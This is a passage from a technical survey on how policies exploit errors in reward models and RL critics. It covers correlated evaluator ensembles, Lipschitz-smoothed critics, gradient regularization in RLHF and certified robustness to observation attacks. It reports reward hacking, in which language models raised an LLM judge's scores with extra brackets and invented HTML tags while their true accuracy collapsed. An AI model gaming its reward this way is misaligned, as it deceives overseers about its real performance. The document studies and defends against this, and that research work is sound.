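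Averaging the scores leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the specific parts by J. The variance of the mean error is therefore

v = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Adding evaluators lowers this variance towards ρσ², but never below it. With ρ = 0.5, four evaluators reduce the variance as much as 1.6 independent ones would, and infinitely many reduce it only as much as two independent ones would.

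Disagreement can be measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. When the mean is subtracted from each score, the true quality and c both cancel, which leaves only the specific errors. The expected disagreement is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The table shows both quantities for four evaluators with σ = 1.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
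| 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 |

The two columns always add up to σ², so for individual errors of a given size, the evaluators that agree most have the least reliable mean. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that the scores are right. Disagreement can still be a useful warning when the specific errors grow from one action to another, as they did for the unlogged actions in SAC-N.

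No other calculation on the scores can detect an error that every evaluator shares. Suppose every evaluator gives an answer 9 points as a list and 7 points as prose. The list may be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good and every evaluator may overrate lists by 2 points. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by adding any function of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error, which leaves every score unchanged. Telling the cases apart requires either outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

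Taking the minimum doesn't remove the shared error c, because the lowest error is c plus the lowest of the specific errors. If the specific errors vary by the same amount for every response, taking the minimum lowers every response's score by the same amount on average and leaves the ranking unchanged. Correlation also makes it much more likely that every evaluator overrates a response. With normally distributed errors and ρ = 0.5, all ten evaluators do so with probability 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 if their errors were independent.

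### What a search can exploit

The variance v describes a typical response, but best-of-N sampling picks the response with the highest score. Suppose the search compares K responses and zₖ is the mean evaluator's error on response k. Afrin and Shihab assume that these errors are no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the average of exp(λzₖ) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. The bound on the largest error then follows in three steps:

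1. For any λ > 0, E[max zₖ] ≤ (1/λ) ln E[exp(λ max zₖ)], by Jensen's inequality.
2. The largest of the K exponentials is at most their sum, so the right-hand side is at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2.
3. This is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K / v), which gives E[max zₖ] ≤ √(2v ln K).

The selected response's error can't exceed the largest error among the K responses, so its expected overstatement is at most √(2v ln K), not counting any constant that the evaluators add to the score of every response to that prompt. The table gives this bound for a search over 32 responses with σ = 1.

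| Evaluators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 2.28 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 2.08 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.95 | 2.51 |
| Infinitely many | 0 | 1.86 | 2.50 |

At ρ = 0.5, increasing the number of evaluators from one to four lowers the bound from 2.63 to 2.08, but adding infinitely many more lowers it only to 1.86. Searching over more responses can cancel this gain. With 1,024 responses, the bound is back at 2.63 even with infinitely many evaluators.

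Regret has a similar bound. The selected response scores at least as high as the best one, so the quality lost can't exceed the difference between their errors. Expected regret relative to the best of the K responses is therefore at most 2√(2v ln K). Both bounds were loose in simulations with normal errors, where average overstatement reached at most 56% of its bound and average regret at most 12% of its bound.

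The bound fails without the assumption about extreme errors. The earlier critic, which badly overrates one action in a million, has an error variance of 0.0001. Using that variance as v for a search over all million actions gives a bound of about 0.05, but the actual overstatement is 10. Afrin and Shihab also warn that when a search adapts to earlier scores, the bound holds only if the errors remain well behaved given those scores. Repeatedly training a policy against the evaluators may violate this condition.

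### Measuring the shared error

Finding the common-mode error requires comparing the evaluators with an outside measure of quality. A stronger reward model is the obvious choice, but its errors look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. If the outside model scores a response too low, every evaluator appears to score it too high by the same amount. This leaves disagreement unchanged but adds the variance of the outside model's error to v, as long as that error is independent of the ensemble's.

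Two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab measure the ensemble's error against each one and take the covariance of the results, so that the outside errors cancel. In a simulation where v was 0.625 and each outside error had variance 1, using one outside measure gave an estimate of 1.626, while using two gave 0.623.

Real reward models may not be independent in this way. The researchers tested two reward models from different model families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The measured regret depended heavily on which model was treated as correct. On the open-ended prompts, it was 4.0 when measured with one model and 7.3 with the other.

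The first audit used five reward models from three families to judge responses from two small language models. A panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent evaluators. Compared with a single evaluator, the panel reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. Regret fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The audit measured quality with another reward model, so these figures include that model's errors. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading language models from seven families provided only about two independent votes.

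Mathematics problems allow a better test because a program can check the final answer. The second audit used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and the ensemble picked one answer per problem. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct when all five evaluators were available.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
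|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 7.5% |
| CARE, which models shared influences on the scores | 9.2% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights chosen to reduce the variance of the error | 10.8% |
| Perfect choice | 36.7% |

None of the methods differed reliably from the plain mean. On average, five evaluators chose the correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they overrated their chosen answers less. The plain mean still failed to choose a correct answer on nearly three-quarters of the problems where one was available. The answer checker revealed these failures, which agreement among the evaluators could not have done. The test covered only one task and a model that got about 3% of its answers right, so the methods might differ on other tasks or models.

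Disagreement might still help decide which examples people should label or a model should train on. Afrin and Shihab tried this in a small pilot, training a language model on either high-disagreement prompts or random ones. Over three pairs of runs, the models trained on high-disagreement prompts scored 0.023 higher on average, but the 95% interval (−0.023 to 0.069) included zero. An earlier study by Gleave and Irving, which Afrin and Shihab cite, found that choosing examples by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing at random.

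Finally, Afrin and Shihab tried to turn the measured error into a certificate, a proved bound on the error and regret of the selected response. The method takes two responses to each of m prompts and compares the ensemble's error on them, which removes any constant specific to the prompt. It uses two outside measures to estimate the variance and adds a margin for the limited sample, giving an upper limit v. With probability at least 1 − δ for the search, the selected response's error, apart from that constant, is then at most

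√(2v ln(K/δ)) + (c/3) ln(K/δ)

where c now stands for the largest error that the scoring scale allows. The bound on regret is twice the same expression with 2K in place of K.

On GSM8K, the two outside measures were the answer checker, which has no error of its own, and a reward model. The researchers calculated certificates for 855 combinations of evaluators, selection methods and search sizes. All the certificates were valid but uninformative. The median estimated variance was 0.017, but the margin for having only 80 prompts was about 0.61, so every certificate limited regret only to at most 1, which is already certain when an answer is either right or wrong.

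Afrin and Shihab calculate that about 100,000 pairs would bring the margin down to the size of the estimated variance. That alone would not make the certificate useful, because with c = 2, K = 32 and δ = 2.5%, the second term of the formula is 4.8 even at zero variance, and no error can exceed 2. A tighter formula that they also use gives 2.9 at the median variance, still above that limit. Checking more answers would improve the estimate of v but leave c unchanged, because a sample can't rule out a larger error on an unchecked answer.

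## Lipschitz control of the critic

Checking a finite set of actions could rule out large errors at unchecked ones if values changed slowly between nearby actions, because an action close to a checked one would then have a similar value. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A critic with a constant of 5, for example, changes its estimate by at most 0.5 when the torque changes by 0.1 newton-metres. Developers can design the critic's network to limit its constant, but the true value's constant depends on the robot and its task, so smoothing the critic doesn't change it.

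### Bounding a network's slope

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The largest singular value of W is the greatest factor by which W can stretch an input. ReLU never moves two inputs further apart. Stretching factors multiply from layer to layer, as *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) sets out for both policies and critics, so a critic with k layers satisfies

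L₁ ≤ σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σₖ

where L₁ is its Lipschitz constant and σᵢ is the largest singular value of layer i. Three layers that each stretch by at most 3 give a bound of 27.

A network's Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the product of its layers' constants, which is only an upper bound. If one layer triples only the first of two numbers and the next triples only the second, the bound is 9, but no input grows by more than a factor of 3. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so most methods use the product.

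Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix W by its largest singular value. Every layer then stretches its input by a factor of at most 1, and so does the whole network. To estimate the singular value with little computation, the program stores a vector and multiplies it by W and then by W's transpose, rescaling it each time. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. The weights change slowly, so one round per pass through the network is enough. A looser version rescales only the layers whose largest singular value exceeds a chosen limit.

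Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, point out that bounding the critic's Lipschitz constant also limits the size of the gradient that the actor follows.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a layer's outputs and divides them by their standard deviation. Apart from a learned rescaling, the resulting vector of n numbers has length √n, however large the original outputs were. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) uses this to show that the size of the last layer's weights limits the critic's estimates, even for actions outside the data. Hussing and colleagues' unit-ball normalization has the same effect.

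Limiting a function's output does not limit its slope. Suppose a layer outputs the pair (h, −h). Layer normalization turns it into (1, −1) when h is positive and (−1, 1) when h is negative, so the result is bounded but jumps at h = 0. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which turns the jump into a very steep slope.

### Error and distance from the data

Let x be any combination of state and action, xᵢ the nearest one in the log, and d the distance between them. Suppose the critic's error at xᵢ is at most ε, and let L₂ be the Lipschitz constant of the true value. Then

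1. Q̂(x) ≤ Q̂(xᵢ) + L₁d, because the critic can rise by at most L₁d.
2. Q̂(xᵢ) ≤ Q(xᵢ) + ε, because the error at the logged point is at most ε.
3. Q(xᵢ) ≤ Q(x) + L₂d, because the true value can fall by at most L₂d.

Together these give

Q̂(x) − Q(x) ≤ ε + (L₁ + L₂)d

and the same steps in the other direction limit underestimation. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.5 and L₂ = 5.

| Distance d | Critic with L₁ = 5 | Constant critic, L₁ = 0 |
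|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

Even a flat critic can be wrong by 5.5 at a distance of 1, because the true value can change over that distance. In practice, such a critic would also be less accurate at the logged points. If two logged torques 0.2 apart have true values that differ by 1.0, the estimates of a critic with L₁ = 1 can differ by at most 0.2, so it is wrong by at least 0.4 at one of them. Lowering L₁ therefore reduces one term of the bound but eventually raises another.

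The bound also doesn't keep d small. It limits how fast overestimation grows with distance, so something else has to limit the distance itself. For example, a critic whose overestimate grows by 1 with each extra newton-metre of torque is perfectly smooth, but it would still lead the actor to the motor's limit.

### A lower bound from data alone

If L₂ is known, a valid lower bound doesn't need a trained critic at all. Suppose the arm's true value changes by at most 3 per newton-metre, and trials have established that a torque of +1 is worth 8.0. Then +1.2 is worth at least 7.4 and +2 at least 5.0. In the earlier table, the critic's estimate for +2 was 9.2 and its true value was 6.0. With several logged points, each gives such a bound, and the highest one applies:

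Q(x) ≥ maxᵢ [qᵢ − L₂ · d(x, xᵢ)]

where qᵢ is the value at logged point i. No search can find an action where this fails, provided that L₂ is correct. But the bound falls in every direction away from a logged point, so in a state that appears in the log, its maximum is always at a logged action. An optimizer that uses it chooses the best action already tried there and never a new one.

In a task with many steps, the log contains rewards and next states but not the values qᵢ. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, compute lower bounds on these values for a fixed policy. They start from very low bounds and repeatedly replace each one with a Bellman target computed from the current bounds. Each round raises the bounds without taking them past the true values, so they are valid whenever the program stops. The proof assumes deterministic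 rewards and transitions.

Tang and colleagues build an upper bound in the same way and prove that the two differ by at most

2L₂R/(1 − γ)

where R is the covering radius, the greatest distance from any state and action to the nearest logged one. With L₂ = 2, γ = 0.95 and R = 0.1, this is 8.

The covering radius shrinks slowly when there are many dimensions. With n logged points spread through k dimensions, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k), so halving it takes 2ᵏ times as much data. For the arm with one motor, described by an angle, a speed and a torque, the factor is 8. An arm with seven joints has 21 such numbers, and the factor is about 2 million. The factor is smaller if the states and actions that matter lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions. Tang and colleagues tested the method on small problems, the largest of which was a simulation of HIV treatment with six patient measurements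 and four possible treatments.

The log can't reveal L₂ either, because the true value could always have a narrow, steep bump between two logged points. For the optimal policy, Tang and colleagues derive a limit from the task itself:

L₂ ≤ L_r/(1 − γL_T)

Here L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward, and L_T is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. With L_r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 10 if L_T is 1 and 100 if L_T is 1.1. The formula gives no limit once γL_T reaches 1. In the HIV simulation, the researchers lowered γ to 0.75 to get a reasonable constant.

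They estimate L_r and L_T from the largest ratios seen in the log, which tends to give values that are too low. If the resulting upper bound falls below the lower bound at a logged point, the constant must be too small, and the program raises it by 10% and starts again. A constant that passes this check may still be too small, since the check can't detect a bump between logged points.

### Tasks where the true value isn't smooth

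For some tasks L₂ is infinite. A tiny change in torque can determine whether a walking robot's foot clears a step or catches it. *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems* (2017) shows, with derivations and simulations, that contact can make the optimal value jump or give it sharp corners. A function with corners can still have a finite Lipschitz constant, but a function with a jump cannot.

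A smooth critic is especially inaccurate near a jump in the true value. Suppose the arm carries a glass that slips whenever the torque exceeds +1, so the true value is 8 up to +1 and 0 beyond it. A critic with L₁ = 5 that is correct at +1 estimates at least 7.5 at +1.1, instead of 0. A steeper critic could follow the drop more closely, so in this case smoothing the critic makes it overestimate more just past the limit, where an actor searching for a little more value is likely to go.

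Simple dynamics can also produce very rough values. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs a task with a one-dimensional state and piecewise linear dynamics, with at most three pieces per action. The task's optimal value function is a fractal that is differentiable nowhere, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. A slightly more complicated version has dynamics with a finite L_T, and its values are just as rough.

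Chaotic systems have a similar problem, because small differences between two runs grow exponentially. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) finds that a policy's return can become a fractal function of its parameters when runs separate faster than discounting shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a separation that grows by just over 1% per step is enough. The same comparison appears in Tang and colleagues' formula, where the limit disappears once γL_T reaches 1.

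### Results with normalized critics

Bjorck and colleagues used spectral normalization to train deeper networks. Their agents learned 15 control tasks from camera images, with ten runs per task. Without spectral normalization, deeper networks often performed worse than the usual small ones, even with layer normalization. On one task where the deeper network failed, the critic's error on its own training data rose, which is evidence against the overfitting that the researchers had suspected. The gradients also grew, and the actor's had large spikes.

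They then applied spectral normalization to every linear layer except the first and last, in both the actor and the critic. Training became stable, the deeper networks improved performance on nearly every task, and the agent beat two leading methods on most of them. The two unnormalized layers could still stretch their inputs by any amount, so this setup doesn't impose a fixed Lipschitz constant on the critic.

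Gogianu and colleagues normalized only the layer before the output in Q-learning agents for 54 Atari games. They compared DQN, C51 (which predicts the whole distribution of returns) and Rainbow (which adds several other improvements to C51). The scores are percentages of human performance.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 358 | 119 |
| DQN, one layer normalized | 720 | 178 |
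| C51 | 779 | 182 |
| C51, one layer normalized | 1,073 | 248 |
| Rainbow | 855 | 227 |

Normalizing every layer made the agents worse. Gogianu and colleagues explain that the true values in these games are often not smooth. In Pong, a wrong move loses a point when the ball is close to the paddle but matters little a moment earlier. A strict Lipschitz limit of 1 can also cause errors in smoother tasks. The arm's true value rises from 2.0 at a torque of −2 to 5.0 at −1, but the critic's values at these torques can differ by at most 1.0, so it must be wrong by at least 1.0 at one of them. Dividing all rewards by 3 would remove the conflict, so the effect of a limit of 1 depends on the scale of the rewards.

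To test whether smoothness explained the gains, Gogianu and colleagues trained 2,400 agents on simplified Atari games and measured the steepest slope of the value with respect to the state during play. Agents with normalized layers were often no smoother than the others, and smoothness correlated only weakly with performance. Adding a penalty to enforce smoothness directly made no difference at best. But when the researchers scaled the weight updates as normalization does, without restricting the function itself, they recovered most of the benefit. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023), a thesis by one of the same researchers, draws the same conclusion.

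*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) gives stronger evidence for smoothness itself. Agents that train on predictions from a learned model of the environment usually need an ensemble of models, seven in this case. The paper argues that the ensemble helps because its varied predictions smooth the value function. If a model's predicted next state is wrong by a distance e, the Bellman target is wrong by at most γe times the value function's Lipschitz constant, so a smoother value function reduces the harm from the model's errors.

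The researchers replaced the ensemble with a single model and smoothed the value function in one of two ways. The first, spectral normalization, limits the slope everywhere. The second, robust regularization, uses Goodfellow and colleagues' attack to find a small change in the state that strongly alters the value, then trains the critic to reduce the resulting difference in value. This limits the slope only near states that occur in training.

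Robust regularization matched or beat the ensemble on five simulated robots, with eight runs each. On the humanoid, it reached the same final performance in about 60% as many steps. Training took 45 hours on Walker, compared with 60 for the ensemble, and 48 hours on Ant, compared with 62. On the three hardest robots, spectral normalization did little better than a single unsmoothed model. On Walker, making its limit strict enough to match the target accuracy of robust regularization produced a much worse policy.

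In a simpler pendulum-balancing test, Lipschitz constant limits between 1,000 and 4,000 worked best, and a limit of 100 made the value function much harder to fit. With L₁ = 1,000, the critic's term in the distance bound is already 100 at d = 0.1, so a limit that allows good performance can still be far too loose for a useful guarantee.

### Training stability and resistance to exploitation

Most of these gains are in stability. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) found that soft actor-critic, which normally needs slowly updated target networks, stayed near zero on Hopper and Walker without them. With layer normalization, it scored equally well with or without them. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that layer normalization also made offline training faster and steadier on two robots. Spectral normalization helps most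 where training is least stable. In Nauman and colleagues' tests on Meta-World, it was one of the weaker methods with 2 updates per step but among the best with 16, when the gradients were orders of magnitude larger.

A more accurate critic doesn't always give a better policy. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) applied layer normalization, spectral normalization and other general methods to critics paired with small actors. Many of these methods reduced errors in the value estimates but improved performance very little.

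Penalizing the critic's slope with respect to the action is a more direct way to weaken the actor's search. *POISE* (2026) tested such a penalty with TD3 on six tasks, as a comparison for its own method, which limits the critic's curvature instead. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger raised the return on one task from 4,491 to 4,975 but cut it on another from 5,304 to 1,512. Penalizing the slope weakens the actor's real improvement as well as its exploitation of the critic.

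One could measure resistance to exploitation by training critics with different amounts of smoothing, freezing them, and running an increasingly strong search against each one while measuring the true value of the selected actions. The studies above report returns, training errors or slopes from agents that were still learning. Those results justify normalization as a default, but they don't show how much overstatement it prevents under a strong search. Robust regularization comes closest, since it reduces the effect of a deliberately chosen change, but that change is to the state, whereas the actor searches over actions.

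### Distance between responses

Defining a Lipschitz constant requires a distance between inputs. For torques, the difference in newton-metres is an obvious choice, but there is no agreed distance between two pieces of text. If distance means the number of changed words, the true reward is not smooth, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. This distance can also be large between answers of equal quality, since a paraphrase can change every word.

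A distance based on meaning would be better. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) suggest using the language model's internal representation of each response. This works only if the representation places a subtly wrong proof far from a correct one, so it has to capture a difference that the reward model may miss. Ackermann and colleagues also concede that in mathematics the true reward might be positive only for one exact answer in one exact format, in which case no reasonable distance would make it smooth.

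### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues' method avoids computing a distance during training. It changes the language model's training and leaves the reward model as it is. If J(θ) is the average score of a policy with weights θ, training maximizes

J(θ) − λ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is taken with respect to the policy's weights, and a large one means that small changes to the weights would alter the score a lot. The penalty steers training away from steep regions and towards flat maxima, where such changes make little difference. The argument that the reward model is more accurate there has three steps.

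**From gradients to flat maxima.** This step relies on earlier work on neural networks, which found that penalizing the gradient favours flat solutions.

**From weights to responses.** The proof treats a response as a point in continuous space, equal to the policy's mean output plus normally distributed noise Z. It also assumes that the reward model's slope changes by at most b per unit of distance. Suppose that moving the weights within some radius lowers the average score by at most Δ and can shift the mean output by D. The reward model's slope at the mean output is then at most

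Δ/D + bD/2 + b · E‖Z‖

This is 0.75 when Δ = 0.2, D = 0.5, b = 1 and the average noise is 0.1. At a sharper maximum with Δ = 1.0, it is 2.35. With a low slope, the policy is unlikely to produce two similar responses with very different scores.

**From responses to accuracy.** Now assume that the *true* reward has Lipschitz constant L. Two responses within a distance δ then differ in true reward by at most Lδ, so people should prefer one to the other with probability at most σ(Lδ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model separates them by more than K, it predicts a probability above σ(K). Whenever K exceeds Lδ, the reward model is wrong about that pair. If a share P of the policy's pairs are like this, the reward model's average loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

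2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013.

The last step proves that sharp differences between a reward model's scores for similar responses imply errors. It doesn't prove that a reward model without such differences is accurate. Real responses are sequences of words, so neither the continuous space nor the smooth true reward describes language models exactly, and the support for the method comes mainly from its experiments.

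Ackermann and colleagues first tested the link between flatness and accuracy by training a billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the true reward. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient rose and then fell. As it fell, the maximum became less sharp and the reward model's loss on the policy's summaries decreased. With resets, the model's summaries beat the human-written ones 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% under a fixed reference. In theory, repeated resets have the same optimum as a weaker KL penalty, but no weaker penalty matched their results, which suggests that the path of training affected the outcome.

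The explicit penalty requires the gradient of a squared gradient, which takes a lot of computation to get exactly. The program therefore approximates it by computing the ordinary gradient, shifting the weights slightly along it, computing the gradient again on the same responses and using the difference. In one setup this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time hardly changed.

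The table compares the methods on Qwen 2.5 models. The first three rows show how often a model's answers to general instructions beat reference answers. The remaining rows show accuracy on GSM8K, where the reward came either from a program that checked the answer and its format or from a small language model that judged the answer.

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
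|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

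Exploitation was clearest with the judge. Although it was given the correct answer to every problem, policies trained without a gradient penalty learned to raise its scores with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a run with the smaller model, the gradient began to grow as the exploitation started. With the penalty, the judge's scores rose more slowly and accuracy kept improving.

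The results for general instructions are harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences that trained the reward model and judged the final answers. The test can therefore detect exploitation of the reward model but not of GPT-4.1 Nano's own biases. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with different reward models, the gradient penalty had its largest advantage with the weaker ones, while resetting the reference worked slightly better than the penalty with the most accurate one.

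Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could favour maxima that are flat but wrong, and that a small gradient would then be falsely reassuring. They saw no such case in their experiments, but a reward model that gives every list two extra points would create one. Once a policy writes only lists, small changes to its weights still produce lists, so the bonus is constant and adds nothing to the gradient.

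## Certified robustness

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers often gives a bound too loose to be useful. Randomized smoothing instead gets a bound by adding noise to the input and averaging the outputs. The proof relies only on the noise, so it works for any network. The bound is called a certificate, and it limits how much the output can change when someone alters the input by a stated amount. Researchers have used such certificates to protect reinforcement learning agents from attackers who falsify their sensor readings. A policy that exploits its critic is a different problem, because the error is in the critic itself rather than in its input.

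### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard certificate for classifiers in 2019. It takes four steps:

1. The program makes many copies of the input x and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. The network classifies all the copies.
3. The smoothed classifier outputs the most common class, A. Write p_A for the probability of class A under the noise and p_B for the probability of the runner-up.
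4. The program computes the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The smoothed classifier outputs A for every input within a distance R of x. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst-case classifier. Moving the input by a distance d moves the centre of the noise by d. This lowers p_A the most when a flat boundary perpendicular to the move separates class A from the rest, and p_A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). By the same argument, p_B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The two bounds are equal at d = R, where both are 50% in the example.

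A program can only estimate p_A from a sample, so it uses a lower confidence limit. If all of 1,000 noisy copies fall in class A, the 95% limit is 0.997, which gives a radius of at most 1.37 at σ = 0.5. With 10,000 copies, the maximum rises only to 1.72. A much larger radius requires more noise, which eventually makes the input unrecognizable.

### Agents under attack

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to Q-learning agents. The attacker can change the agent's observation by up to a distance ε at every step. The agent averages each action's value estimate over noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. To get a radius, *CROP* rescales the averages so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1, then uses them in place of p_A and p_B.

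Suppose values range from 0 to 10, the two best actions have average values of 8 and 7, and σ = 0.5. The radius is 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.7)) ≈ 0.08. Changes smaller than this can't alter the agent's choice. More noise makes the averages more stable but shrinks the best action's lead, so the best σ depends on the task.

If no action changes during an episode, the return in a deterministic environment doesn't change either. But a single step with a small radius can break this guarantee, so Wu and colleagues also bound the return directly, in three ways.

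- **Average return:** an attack lowers it by at most √(2/π) · ε√H/σ times the range of possible returns.
- **Percentiles:** the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the percentile Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ) without an attack.
- **Search:** the program works out which actions the attacker could cause in each state, follows every episode that could result, and reports the lowest return. This requires a deterministic environment.

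With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the first bound subtracts 80% of the range of returns. The second bound guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of returns without an attack.

Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods on two Atari games, a pole-balancing task and a driving simulation. The percentile bound was much tighter than the bound on the average. The bound from the search often equalled the return under a real attack, so no higher bound was possible in those cases. Results depended heavily on the game. Agents playing Freeway tolerated noise up to σ = 1.0. In Pong, the suitable range for most methods was only 0.01 to 0.03, and the search gave a useful bound only for small attacks.

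Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider a stronger attacker, with one budget B that limits the length of the vector formed by joining all its changes over the episode. The attacker can save its budget for critical moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong, and can adapt to what the agent has done so far. The standard proof fails against an attacker that adapts, because it can infer something about the noise from the agent's actions and use this to choose its next change. The noisy observations then no longer follow a normal distribution around a shifted centre.

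The new proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. It then shows that, in the worst case, spreading the budget over many steps does no more damage than spending it all on one number in the first observation. This brings back the ordinary formula. If the agent reaches a goal with probability p under noise alone, it does so under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

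An agent that wins 90% of the time with smoothing noise σ = 0.2 will still win at least 61% of the time against an attack with budget B = 0.2, and at least 24% against one with B = 0.4. For tasks with graded returns, the program applies the bound to the chance of exceeding each possible return and combines the results.

Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per task and computed bounds with 95% confidence. On pole balancing and a one-point version of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, the guaranteed average for the smoothed agent was higher than the average an undefended agent achieved under attack. For a full 21-point game of Pong, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. The formula allows for tasks in which one early change ruins every later reward, whereas each point in Pong has little effect on the next. Kumar and colleagues prove that no better formula exists without assumptions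 about the task.

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) obtained tighter bounds for the same kind of attacker. A limited attack can shift the distribution of episodes only so far from the one produced by noise alone. Their method finds the lowest average return of any distribution within that limit by optimizing over two numbers. They used 1,000 episodes to find those numbers and 10,000 more to compute a bound with 99% confidence. The bounds improved most on Freeway, and the advantage shrank as the noise increased. On pole balancing, each bound took 0.016 seconds to compute, compared with 0.039 for the earlier method.

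Mu and colleagues also cover an attacker who replaces a limited number of the agent's actions. To handle this attacker, the agent has to act randomly some of the time during both training and testing.

### Stable errors

All these certificates apply to a fixed policy whose inputs or actions are disturbed. The bounds on return concern real rewards, because they come from running the policy in its environment, but they don't test the critic. Certificates for the critic's own output guarantee little about the reward. Kumar and colleagues point out that an earlier method, by Lütjens and colleagues, essentially guarantees only that the network's value estimate is stable.

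Suppose a critic estimates the value of every torque between +1 and +2 as 10, but their true value is 0. Small changes to the torque don't change the estimate, so the critic passes any test of stability there while being wrong by 10. The radius of 0.08 in the earlier example has the same limitation. It depends only on the estimates of 8 and 7, so it would be the same even if the action with an estimate of 8 were worthless.

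Averaging a critic over noisy torques, much as TD3 does in its targets, would remove narrow errors but not wide ones. If a false peak is 10 points high and 0.01 newton-metres wide, noise with σ = 0.1 newton-metres reduces its height to about 0.4. A peak one newton-metre wide keeps its height in the middle. Smoothing also gives the critic a known Lipschitz constant, but the error bound based on distance from the data still depends on how fast the true value changes.

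The certificates also hold only against an adversary with a limited budget, and the actor has no such limit. In the policy-smoothing example, the guaranteed chance of winning falls from 24% at a budget of B = 0.4 to about 0.01% at B = 1. Each actor update also produces a new policy, which the old policy's certificate doesn't cover. Even the action certificate from Mu and colleagues assumes that most of the agent's actions stay unchanged.

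### Robust training and accuracy

Networks usually need special training to get large certificates. In tests by Wu and colleagues, RADIAL gave the best results on Freeway. It penalizes a network if a small change to the observation could make another action look better than the best one. This training may make the value estimates less accurate.

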